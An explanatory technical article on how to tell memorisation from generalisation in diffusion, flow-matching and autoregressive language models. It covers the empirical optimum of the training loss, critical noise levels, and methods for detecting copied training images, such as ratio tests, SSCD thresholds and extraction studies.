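# Telling memorisation from generalisation in generative models, and whether the training optimum predicts what trained networks do

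## What it means for a generative model to copy or to learn

A generative model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as photographs, speech, text or proteins. Developers make one by adjusting the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, using a finite training set of n examples. *Diffusion and Flow Matching* (Bertrand and Massias, 2026) describes the task as drawing new samples from the unknown distribution that the n examples came from.

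The unknown source is the data distribution. For a model of cat pictures, *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes it as the hypothetical space of possible pictures of cats, with each training picture one sample from it. A distribution also fixes how often each kind of picture occurs. For example, tabbies might occur more often than hairless cats.

A network learns only from its training set, so it could do very well at its training task by storing the n examples and reproducing them. For the main kinds of generative model, we can work out exactly what a perfect solution to the training task would do, and it would largely reproduce the training examples. Yet trained models usually produce pictures and sentences that appear nowhere in their training data.

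### Diffusion, flow matching and next-token prediction

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image from the training set, adds Gaussian noise (an independent random number from a bell curve for every pixel) and passes the result to the network, which estimates the clean image. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of that estimate. It repeats this at many noise levels, from faint grain to noise that hides almost all of the picture. The trained network is called the denoiser. Because the error is squared, the best estimate is an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability. This average is a blur at high noise and becomes close to a single picture at low noise.

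To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, has the denoiser estimate a clean image, moves a small step towards the estimate, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level until no noise is left. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a refinement from coarse to fine. It also describes the models in terms of the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy data, which points in the direction that makes a noisy image more probable. A denoiser gives the score up to a known rescaling, so papers about "learning the score" and "learning to denoise" are about the same thing.

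Flow matching is similar to diffusion but uses a different formulation. The program draws a noise image x₀, a training image x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them into xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network takes this mixture and predicts the difference x₁ − x₀, which acts as a velocity. Generation starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocity until t = 1. When the starting noise is Gaussian, Bertrand and Massias treat flow matching and diffusion as equivalent, and results about one generally carry over to the other.

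Most language models, by contrast, are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales would probably rate "time" the most likely continuation of "once upon a". A separate sampling procedure then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If the procedure always picks the most probable token, the same prompt always gives the same output. Most procedures choose partly at random, so a stored passage may come out on one run and not on the next.

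### Novelty, fidelity and diversity

"Generalisation" is hard to define for generative models because there are no correct answers to score their outputs against. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) split it into two properties. Novelty means that the samples are not copies of training examples, and fidelity means that they match the data distribution in quality and frequency. Generalisation requires both. A model can easily achieve novelty alone by outputting pure noise, or fidelity alone by replaying its training set.

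Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, add diversity as a third requirement. A model of dog pictures that draws only spaniels has failed to learn what dogs look like, even if every picture is excellent and none repeats a training image. Under Marion and Wu's definition, this is already poor fidelity because the frequencies are wrong, but there are good reasons to check diversity separately. The most widely used score for image models, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the mean and covariance of generated and real images in the feature space of a neural network. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that FID does not separate image quality from variety. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, raise the related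 difficulty that two models can produce very similar samples because both have captured the same part of the data distribution and missed the rest.

Diversity does nothing to expose copying, though. A model that replays all n training examples is exactly as diverse as its training set.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorised" both for what a model contains and for what it outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions for courts and legal scholars, who had been misunderstanding one another. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorisation in this sense is a property of the model and arises during training.

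The other two terms concern outputs. Regurgitation happens when a model generates a near-exact copy of training data, whatever the user had in mind. Extraction is the case in which the user set out to get the copy. (Security researchers use "extraction" a little differently, for attacks that recover training data from a model.)

Their standard example is a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from the training set of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Given only her name as a prompt, the model produced the same photograph, slightly shifted and grainier. They contrast this with pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, which a user made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The character is recognisable, and its owner might well object, but no such scene existed for the model to store. The pictures combine things the model had learned separately, so they are not memorised.

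When a short prompt makes a model produce a long passage that was not in the prompt, the passage must have come from the model's parameters. This answers the objection that the copying is all in the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen illustrated that objection with a toothpick, which "contains" today's newspaper if its length is measured finely enough and converted into binary and then into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer with a trivial program that prints whatever someone types into it. Such a program can also "generate" any article, but only after someone types in the whole article. The argument from short prompts is very strong for a particular photograph or several hundred words of journalism. It is weaker for a short or formulaic text, which a model might produce without having stored any one example of it.

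A regurgitated copy shows that the model had memorised the example, but failing to extract a copy doesn't show that it hadn't, because people may not have tried the right prompt, or tried it often enough. Google Books is roughly comparable. Its search page shows only snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten, but its database holds complete scans.

Some researchers use "memorisation" more broadly. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) study "structural memorisation", a systematic difference in how a diffusion model treats training images and unseen ones, whether or not it ever outputs a copy. They find that image models denoise their training images better than images from the same source that were held out for testing, and that the gap widens with longer training and larger models. This gap is a trace of the training set, but it is not memorisation in Cooper and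 Grimmelmann's sense, because a model can show it while generating only new images.

### Why fitting the data perfectly is a different matter here

Much of what researchers believe about overfitting comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to predict a label from an input, such as the species from a photograph. Large networks often fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new inputs. This is called benign overfitting, and it is contrary to the textbook view that such networks should do badly on new inputs. As networks grow, their error on new data can also follow a "double descent", in which it falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit all the training data, and then falls again.

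The usual explanation is that many different functions fit the same data and training does not select among them at random. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes that gradient-based training seems to favour solutions that generalise well. Anything in the architecture, training procedure or loss that favours some solutions over others is called an inductive bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with points that lie on a straight line. Countless high-order polynomials pass through all of them, but if the loss penalises higher powers more heavily, the fitted curve is the line. This is a soft bias, since the model can still fit a wigglier curve if the data require it. A convolutional network has a hard bias. Each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the image (locality), and the same weights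 apply everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output in the same way (translation equivariance).

Training a denoiser resembles ordinary regression, with a noisy image as the input and the clean image as the target. But an ordinary regression loss constrains the network only at the n training inputs, and benign overfitting depends on the network's freedom elsewhere. A denoising loss constrains the network everywhere, because it averages over all possible noise, and Gaussian noise can carry a training image to any point in image space, however small the probability. Only one function minimises this loss, and generating with it returns the training examples. An inductive bias therefore can't pick a good solution from among several perfect fits, as it can in regression, and a diffusion model produces new images only if something keeps the trained network away from the minimum.

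Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. The training loss is small when the network is close to the score of the noised training set, and the loss on the data distribution is small when the network is close to the score of the noised data distribution. No function can be close to both scores unless the scores are close to each other, and they show that in most practical settings this requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. The result holds for every architecture. They also trained image models of increasing size to convergence on part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The smallest models produced poor images, the medium-sized ones produced new images, and the largest reproduced the training set.

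Double descent can still occur in diffusion models. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) note that real training uses a finite number m of noise draws per image, about 2,000 in two standard set-ups, rather than averaging over all noise. They fixed the draws in advance and trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small grey photographs of faces. They also studied a simplified model that they could solve exactly. In the solvable model, the error on new data starts to rise once the model's size is comparable to n, the number of training images, and peaks when the size is comparable to n times m. Beyond the peak the error falls again, but it levels off above its earlier minimum. The bias that helps overfitted regression models generalise is also present in these networks, but here it pulls them towards the function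 that memorises, which is why Urfin and colleagues call the overfitting "malign". Their results don't really conflict with those of Farghly and colleagues, whose loss averages over all the noise. As m grows, the peak moves to ever larger models, so in the limit only the rising part of the curve remains.

A model can still overfit its training data without copying it. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) analyse very wide networks in an idealised regime where training behaves like a classical kernel method, with about as many examples as dimensions. In this regime, the training loss can fall almost to zero without the model reproducing any training example, because the network fits the data with narrow bumps around the training points and the generation path misses them. Away from the bumps, the network has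 lost the structure of the data and behaves like a denoiser for pure noise, so the model has not learned either. The networks in this analysis can generate at best a Gaussian approximation to the data, so the result gives little indication of how often the same thing happens in a working image generator, but it does show that a low training loss does not prove copying.

If a long passage occurs once in the training text, a language model minimises its loss on that passage by memorising it, giving probability one to each token that actually followed.

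### What depends on the answer

A model that has memorised medical records can leak them. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorised large numbers of its articles. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorised a work is itself a "copy" of that work under US copyright law, though they leave open whether the copy infringes. Memorisation also makes evaluation less reliable. Jiralerspong and colleagues imagine a "copycat" model that only outputs its training images, which would get a perfect score of 0 under the usual way of computing FID on CIFAR-10.

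In practice, it matters how people can tell whether a trained model has copied its training data or learned from it. A more theoretical question is whether the function that minimises the training loss predicts what a trained network will do. If it did, diffusion models would only reproduce their training data, and for the most part they do not. Marion and Wu sort the proposed explanations into three families: the network has too little capacity to memorise its training set, the training procedure keeps it from reaching the optimum, or the architecture steers it towards a different solution. In their view, the training procedure largely explains why large models do not copy, since the time a model needs to start memorising grows in proportion to the training set size, n. They consider what the network learns before that point a harder problem that is still open.

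## Working out what a perfectly trained model would generate

A diffusion model's training loss can be minimised by hand if the denoiser can be any function. The resulting denoiser, the empirical optimum, depends only on the training examples and the noise level.

### The best denoiser for a finite training set

Call the training examples a₁, …, aₙ. Each is a list of d numbers. For a CIFAR-10 photograph d is 3,072, which is 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. Training picks one of the n at random and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level. The noisy versions of aᵢ form a bell-shaped cloud centred on aᵢ, so the noisy training data as a whole form a mixture of n equal Gaussian clouds, one around each training example. (Many diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, which only rescales the formulas below.)

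Now take one noisy image y. Any of the n examples could have produced it, but those close to y are more probable sources. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that y came from aᵢ:

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − aⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖y − aᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between the images y and aᵢ. The formula is a softmax of the negative squared distances, each divided by twice the noise variance. A softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

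If the denoiser outputs D at y, its expected squared error there is Σᵢ wᵢ(y)·‖D − aᵢ‖². Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives a weighted average of the training examples:

D̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y)·aᵢ

An unrestricted function can take any value at y without affecting its values elsewhere, so choosing the best value at each point separately gives the best function overall. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, prove the equivalent result for the score, which is (D̂(y) − y)/σ², a vector pointing from the noisy image towards the weighted average. They also show that the minimiser does not depend on how the loss weights the different noise levels. That weighting can still affect what a real network learns.

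The same reasoning gives the best velocity for flow matching, which Gao and Li (2024), in *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?*, and Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, both write out. At a point x and time t it is

û(x, t) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, t)·(aᵢ − x)/(1 − t)

where the weights λᵢ are the softmax of −‖x − t·aᵢ‖² / 2(1 − t)². Dividing x by t turns the mixture of noise and image into an image with noise of level (1 − t)/t, and the λᵢ are then exactly the denoiser's weights at that level. At t = 0 all the weights are equal, so every path sets off towards the average of the training set. As t approaches 1 the denominator vanishes, and the velocity grows without limit everywhere except at the training examples.

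### An example with two training points

Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1, and the noisy input is 0.2. The input is 0.8 from +1 and 1.2 from −1. The formula for the denoised value simplifies to tanh(0.2/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1.

| Noise level σ | Weight on −1 | Weight on +1 | Denoised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
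| 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |

At noise level 1, an input of 0.2 is weak evidence about which example it came from, so the best estimate lies between the two. At noise level 0.1, the input could have come from −1 only if the noise were twelve standard deviations from zero, so the best estimate is almost exactly +1.

A deterministic sampler that lowers the noise level from σ to σ′ moves the current value towards the denoised value, leaving a fraction σ′/σ of the gap between them. A sample that starts at 0.2 with noise level 1 has a denoised value of 0.197, so the step to noise level 0.3 barely moves it, to 0.198. At that point the denoised value is 0.976, and the step to noise level 0.1 takes the sample to 0.717. The denoised value is then 1 to about sixty decimal places, and the last step, to zero noise, moves the sample to that value.

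With fine enough steps, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. A start at exactly 0 stays there because the two pulls cancel. Baptista and colleagues prove more generally that, under the empirical optimum, a deterministic path can end only on a training example or on a boundary between the regions nearest to different examples. If the training examples −1 and +1 were drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, values such as 0.5 should be common, but this model would almost never produce one.

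Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the collapse to positive feedback. As the sample approaches one training example, the weight on that example grows, which pulls the sample closer still. They also argue more abstractly that exact generation reverses the noising process, so it must return the distribution that process started from, which in training was the n examples with probability 1/n each. A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces both the training examples and their frequencies, so a picture that appears twice in the training set comes out twice as often as one that appears once.

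### How much data would prevent the collapse

In the example, the outcome was settled somewhere between noise levels 1 and 0.3. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) works out where this happens when n and d are both large and the model follows the empirical optimum exactly. It divides generation into three phases. In the first, the sample is little more than noise. In the second, it settles into a broad class, such as pandas or seashores in one of the paper's experiments, but does not yet depend on any particular training picture. In the third, below a critical noise level, it moves towards a single training example and ends there. Above that level, the noisy training data look practically the same as noisy data from the true source, so fitting them perfectly does no harm.

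The critical level follows from a comparison of volumes. In many dimensions, nearly all the noisy versions of an example lie at about the same distance from it, σ√d, so they fill a ball whose volume is proportional to σᵈ. Noisy samples from the data distribution fill a larger region. If the data form Gaussian clusters with standard deviation s in every direction, the volume of that region is proportional to (s² + σ²)^(d/2). At high noise the n balls overlap and cover the region. At low noise they are separate islands, and a sample on one of them can only end at the example in its centre. The changeover comes when the balls have just enough volume to fill the region, n·σᵈ = (s² + σ²)^(d/2). Solving for the noise level gives

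σ_c² = s² / (n^(2/d) − 1)

Biroli and colleagues express this as a time in the noising process and reach the same answer by a separate calculation borrowed from the physics of glasses.

Because of the exponent 2/d, extra data barely lowers the critical noise level when d is large. Delaying the collapse until the noise falls to the spread of the data (σ_c = s) takes 2^(d/2) examples. That is only 32 in ten dimensions, but for images the size of CIFAR-10's it is 2^1536, a number with 463 digits. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the formula puts the critical noise level at about 12s, and doubling the number of images would lower it only to about 11.5s. These figures overstate the problem for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so photographs fill much less of the space than images with independent pixels would, and the collapse comes at a lower noise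 level.

Farghly and colleagues derived their exponential requirement by comparing losses, so two quite different arguments lead to the same requirement. But even an exponentially large training set only delays the collapse, because a sampler that uses the exact optimum and runs to zero noise still ends on a training example.

To test the theory on photographs, Biroli and colleagues trained large networks on two small sets of images, 2,000 from ImageNet and 200 from LSUN, a collection of scenes. They duplicated partly generated samples at various noise levels, let the two copies continue with independent noise, and recorded how often both ended on the same training image. The copies went from almost never matching to almost always matching close to the predicted noise level. The sets had to be this small because with more images the network could not reproduce the optimum's abrupt behaviour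 at low noise. The experiment therefore confirms the theory for networks trained nearly to the optimum, which is not how developers normally train image generators.

Bertrand and colleagues examined the optimum directly, without using a trained network. They mixed 256 training images with noise and compared the optimal velocity with the direction from the noise to the particular image used in each mixture. On CIFAR-10, the two directions became nearly identical before t = 0.2, when the noise still has four times the weight of the image. On a two-dimensional toy data set, also with 50,000 points, they came to coincide only at middle to late times. So for images, a single training example dominates the average that defines the optimal velocity for most of the generation path.

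Biroli and colleagues think real models avoid the collapse because their networks learn a smoother function than the optimum. They warn that smoothing at high noise, where the sample settles into a class, could lead to realistic pictures with the classes in the wrong proportions.

### The right answer has a higher training loss

If the training set of −1 and +1 came from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best denoiser would divide the noisy input by 1 + σ². For an input of 0.2 at noise level 0.3, it would return 0.18, while the empirical optimum returns 0.98. Averaged over the two training examples that could have produced the input, the squared error is 0.675 for the correct output and 0.046 for the empirical optimum. The difference, 0.629, is the squared distance between the two outputs.

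Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, prove that this holds in general. At every noise level, the training loss of the true score (the score of the noisy data distribution) exceeds the minimum by the average squared distance between the true and empirical scores, measured on noisy training data. For data in well-separated clusters, they also prove that at low noise this gap is at least of order d/σ², provided the number of examples is at most exponential in the dimension d. The gap therefore grows with image size and as the noise falls. A large enough network that had learned the true score could still lower its training loss by moving towards memorisation.

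Ye and colleagues construct a plain feedforward network that approximates the empirical score, with a number of parameters that grows in proportion to n, apart from logarithmic factors. The size of their network for the true score depends on the accuracy ε and the smoothness β of the data distribution, but not on n. Their theorem shows that networks of these sizes are sufficient but does not rule out smaller ones, so it does not prove their claim that representing the empirical score requires a network that grows with n. The network for the true score is "compact" only in that its size does not depend on n. The bound on its size is roughly ε^(−d/2β), which is 10^768 parameters for a CIFAR-sized image with β = 2 and ε = 0.1.

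Their result on steepness is a better reason to expect that the empirical score is hard for networks to represent, because here they prove a lower bound. When the training examples are far apart compared with the noise, the steepest slope of the empirical score grows at least in proportion to 1/σ⁴. In the two-point example at noise level σ = 0.1, the denoised value swings from −0.96 to +0.96 as the input moves from −0.02 to +0.02. The score's slope at the midpoint is 9,900, whereas the slope of the bell curve's true score is never steeper than 1. With more training examples, the function has to switch like this at more boundaries.

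Ye and colleagues also tested whether shrinking a trained network would reduce copying. They trained a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% of its samples were much closer to one training image than to any other. They then removed the fifth of its attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the image) that contributed least at low noise, and trained the rest a little longer. Copying fell to 68.6%. Removing a random fifth lowered it slightly further, to 66.9%, but gave a worse FID (17.1 against 15.1). Both reductions were modest, and choosing the heads by their role at low noise instead of at random improved image quality but not novelty.

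### The optimum of next-token prediction is a table of counts

A language model's training loss has an even simpler minimum. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups the training text by context, meaning the tokens that come before the one to predict. The loss is then the entropy of the continuations in the training text, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the model's probabilities, which is zero only when the two are equal. So the empirical optimum gives each token a probability equal to the number of times it followed the context, divided by the number of times the context occurred. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result.

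Take a training set of four short texts: "the cat sat" twice, "the cat ran" once and "the dog barked" once.

| Context | Counts in the training set | Probabilities at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat 3, dog 1 | cat 3/4, dog 1/4 |
| the cat | sat 2, ran 1 | sat 2/3, ran 1/3 |
| the dog | barked 1 | barked 1 |

A model that follows this table generates "the cat sat" with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and each of the other two texts with probability 1/4. These are the frequencies in the training set, so the model reproduces its training data just as the optimal diffusion model does. But its average loss after "the cat" is still about 0.64 (in natural logarithms), because the context does not determine which verb follows.

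If "the dog" occurs only once in the training data, a perfectly trained model gives its recorded continuation probability 1. In ordinary prose, most passages longer than a few dozen words are unique, so given the opening of a training document, the model would reproduce the rest. It can generate new text only if its context window is short. With a one-word window, a model trained on "the cat sat" and "a cat ran" could also generate "the cat ran", because it would predict the verb from "cat" alone. Modern language models have windows thousands of tokens long, so a perfectly trained one would rarely combine passages in this way.

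The table has no entry for "the bird" because that context never occurred in the training data. The formula would divide zero by zero, and no term in the loss involves this context, so any prediction for it achieves the same minimum. *LLM Biases* requires every context to have occurred at least once for its proof to hold. A language model could match the table perfectly and still respond to new prompts either sensibly or with nonsense, depending on the network's inductive bias. In diffusion, by contrast, the loss determines the best prediction for every input.

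Baptista and colleagues note that the optimum is also undefined for conditions absent from the training data. In a text-to-image generator, the condition is the caption. If every caption in the training set is unique, the best denoiser returns a known caption's picture whatever the noise, and the loss does not constrain what it returns for a new caption.

Matching the table exactly takes a lot of parameters. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k parameters can match arbitrary next-token probabilities for at most k/(V − 1) contexts, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 20,000 contexts, far fewer than any large training set contains. This result sets a minimum model size, which Ye and colleagues' construction does not. But the minimum applies to matching arbitrary probabilities exactly,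 and a model can reproduce a passage without doing that, because the correct token only has to be the most probable one at each step.

### What the derivation assumes

Bertrand and Massias minimise the loss over all measurable functions, which in practice means any function. Gao and Li call this condition "enough capacity". A real network can represent only some functions, and the best of these may behave quite differently from the best function overall. For example, Kamb and Ganguli derive a different optimum for networks that must respect locality and translation equivariance.

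The derivation also assumes that training reaches the minimum exactly. A real run ends after a finite number of steps, and a diffusion model is trained on only a finite number of noise draws. Language models usually cannot reach the minimum even in principle. As Thrampoulidis points out, a softmax with finite weights never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a model can only approach the zeros in the table as its weights grow.

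Finally, generation must be free of numerical error. In the two-point example, a single step from noise level 1 to zero would have returned 0.197, a blend of the two training examples. Stopping at a small positive noise level also changes the result, because an otherwise exact sampler then returns a training example with some noise left on it. Baptista and colleagues class both errors as controllable, along with the small error from starting with pure noise instead of fully noised data. Developers can shrink all three by taking finer steps, stopping later and starting from more noise, which leaves the error in the learned score. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, therefore describe the generalisation of trained networks as "a statement about what they fail to fit".

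## Comparing generated samples with the training set

Real networks don't reach the empirical optimum, and we can't use the formula to calculate how often a particular network copies. The most direct way to measure this is to generate many samples and look for each one in the training set. An auditor has to choose a way to represent the images, find the nearest training example to each sample, set a threshold for what counts as a copy, check the threshold on images that cannot be copies, and report the proportion of copies with its uncertainty.

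### Pixel distance and the ratio test

The simplest way to compare two images is to measure the straight-line distance between their pixel values, but a fixed threshold on this distance works badly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried one on samples from models trained on CIFAR-10, and nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. On their scale from 0 to 1, one new picture of a sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A real copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away.

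The ratio test therefore uses relative distance. It counts a sample as a copy if d₁/d₂ is below 1/3, where d₁ is the distance from the sample to its nearest training example and d₂ is the distance to the second nearest. The test comes from Yoon, Choi and colleagues' *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, and *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) gives it in this form. The ratio is close to 1 for the sky and roughly a third for the real copy.

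A sample on the line between two training examples counts as a copy if it lies in the quarter of the line next to either example. In the earlier example, with training points −1 and +1, any value from 0.5 to 2 counts as a copy of +1, and any value from −2 to −0.5 as a copy of −1. A perfect model of the standard bell curve would produce such values 57% of the time without having copied anything. These false positives are much less likely with images, because in thousands of dimensions the nearest and second-nearest neighbours of a new image usually lie at similar distances.

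Papers also apply the test differently. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) sets its threshold on squared distances. A threshold of 1/3 on squared distances corresponds to 0.58 on ordinary distances, which is much more lenient than 1/3 on ordinary distances. For CIFAR images, *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) takes the second neighbour only from the same class, because the second neighbour of a generated car could otherwise be a deer.

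The ratio test fails when the training set contains near-duplicates. If the set contains two almost identical versions of a photograph, a perfect copy is about equally close to both, so the ratio is near 1 and the test classifies the copy as new. This is a serious weakness because models copy duplicated examples most readily. Nasr and colleagues instead divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. One duplicate barely changes that average, but the test could still miss a copy of a picture that has dozens of duplicates. An auditor can also remove near-duplicates from the training set before searching it.

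### Copy detection with learned features

Pixel distance misses copies that differ from the original in trivial ways. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, which gives the largest possible distance. Changing the colours of a photograph can also produce a large distance.

Most recent studies of image models therefore compare learned features, usually those from SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a network that Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They built it at Meta to help moderators recognise images that people edit and upload again. SSCD turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, its descriptor. It learns from two altered versions of each image, made by flipping, cropping, blurring or recolouring it, or by adding text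 or emoji. Training makes the descriptors of the two versions similar and those of different images dissimilar. A further term in the loss pushes neighbouring descriptors apart, so that a given distance means roughly the same thing for all kinds of image. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their descriptors, which is 1 when the descriptors are identical.

Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on 50,000 query images, of which 10,000 were edited copies of pictures in a collection of one million. The best version of the standard-size network reached an average precision of 61.5%, compared with 13.1% for SimCLR, the general-purpose method that SSCD builds on.

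There is no agreed similarity threshold for memorisation. Marion and Wu count a sample as memorised if its similarity to at least one training image exceeds 0.6, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same figure. Other studies use 0.5 or 0.75. The software's documentation, *sscd copy detection*, reports that 90% of the image pairs above 0.75 in its benchmark are copies. That percentage doesn't apply to generated images, because it depends on how common copies are. In Pizzi and colleagues' test, one query in five was a copy. If one generated image in a thousand were a copy, and SSCD made errors at the same rates, 3.5% of the images above the threshold would be copies.

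A high threshold also misses some real copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) measured SSCD similarity for prompts already known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images. In version 1.4, the average was 0.88 for copies of whole images and 0.78 for "template" copies, which reproduce most of an image but change some of its details. In version 2.0, the average for template copies was 0.74, just below the strictest of the usual thresholds. SSCD can also match distinct images that share a layout. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove duplicates from a large image collection, shows such false matches between pictures made from the same template. Pizzi and colleagues report that SSCD can also match different photographs of the same landmark, and that it is imprecise on images containing only text.

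### Calibrating the threshold on held-out images

An auditor can run held-out images, which the model has never seen, through the same search as the generated samples. Any match for a held-out image is a false alarm, provided that the training set contains no near-duplicate of it. The auditor can then choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. If one held-out image in a thousand exceeds the threshold, ten matches among 10,000 generated samples would be no evidence of copying, but a hundred would be strong evidence.

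Real images can provide a baseline for both the ratio test and SSCD. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, plot the ratio of distances for test images next to the ratio for generated ones, and measure copying at several thresholds instead of one. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared each training image with its closest match in the rest of the training set, and used those similarities as the baseline. When the model was trained on 300 photographs of faces, most generated images were far closer to the training set than the training images were to one another. With the full set of 30,000, the two distributions largely overlapped.

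Held-out images are a fair comparison only if they resemble the generated ones. Generated images can be smoother than photographs, which brings them closer in pixel distance to many training images, so a fixed threshold wrongly flags more of them as memorised.

The sizes of the two sets also matter when an auditor compares distances directly. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) divides a sample's distance to the nearest training example by its distance to the nearest held-out example, and takes values below 1 as a sign of copying. But with 80% of the data in training and 20% held out, the training examples are four times as dense, so even a new sample will tend to be closer to one of them. This alone would lower the ratio to about 0.5 in two dimensions, but only to about 0.99 in a hundred. Using equal numbers of training and held-out examples removes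 the bias.

An auditor can estimate how many copies a search misses by making artificial copies and counting how many the search finds. Held-out images don't show this. Somepalli and colleagues compared ten feature extractors this way, and their results help in judging how well a search finds partial copies.

### From a count to a rate

*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* reports the percentage of samples that count as copies. It estimates the error in that percentage by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new sets from the samples at random and measuring how much the percentage varies. This fails when no sample counts as a copy, because no redrawn set can contain one either and the estimated error is therefore zero.

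If a proportion p of a model's output consists of copies, the probability that M independent samples contain none is (1 − p)ᴹ. With M = 10,000, this probability falls to 5% when p is 0.0003. So if a search of 10,000 samples finds no copies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 copies per million images, at the 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit is about 3/M, so showing that fewer than one image in a million is a copy would take about three million samples without a match. The limit doubles if the search detects only half of all copies, and it applies only to the prompts used in the audit.

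The percentage of samples that copy training images also doesn't show how many training images a model has stored. One model might output the same training photograph in 5% of its samples, and another might output 500 different training photographs, each in 0.01% of its samples. Both models copy at a rate of 5%, but the second has exposed 500 times as many training images.

### The first large searches

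Nasr and colleagues (usually cited as Carlini and colleagues, 2023) tried to recover as many training images as they could. They tested Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised that picture. To avoid matching pictures that merely shared a grey background, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles as the distance between two pictures. Finally, they compared the candidates with the training images, first by pixel distance, which confirmed 94 copies, and then by eye.

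| Model | Images generated | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 175 million, from 350,000 captions | 109 |
| Imagen (Google, 2 billion parameters) | 500,000, from 1,000 captions | 23 |
| 16 models trained on halves of CIFAR-10 | about 1.05 million, without captions | 1,280 |

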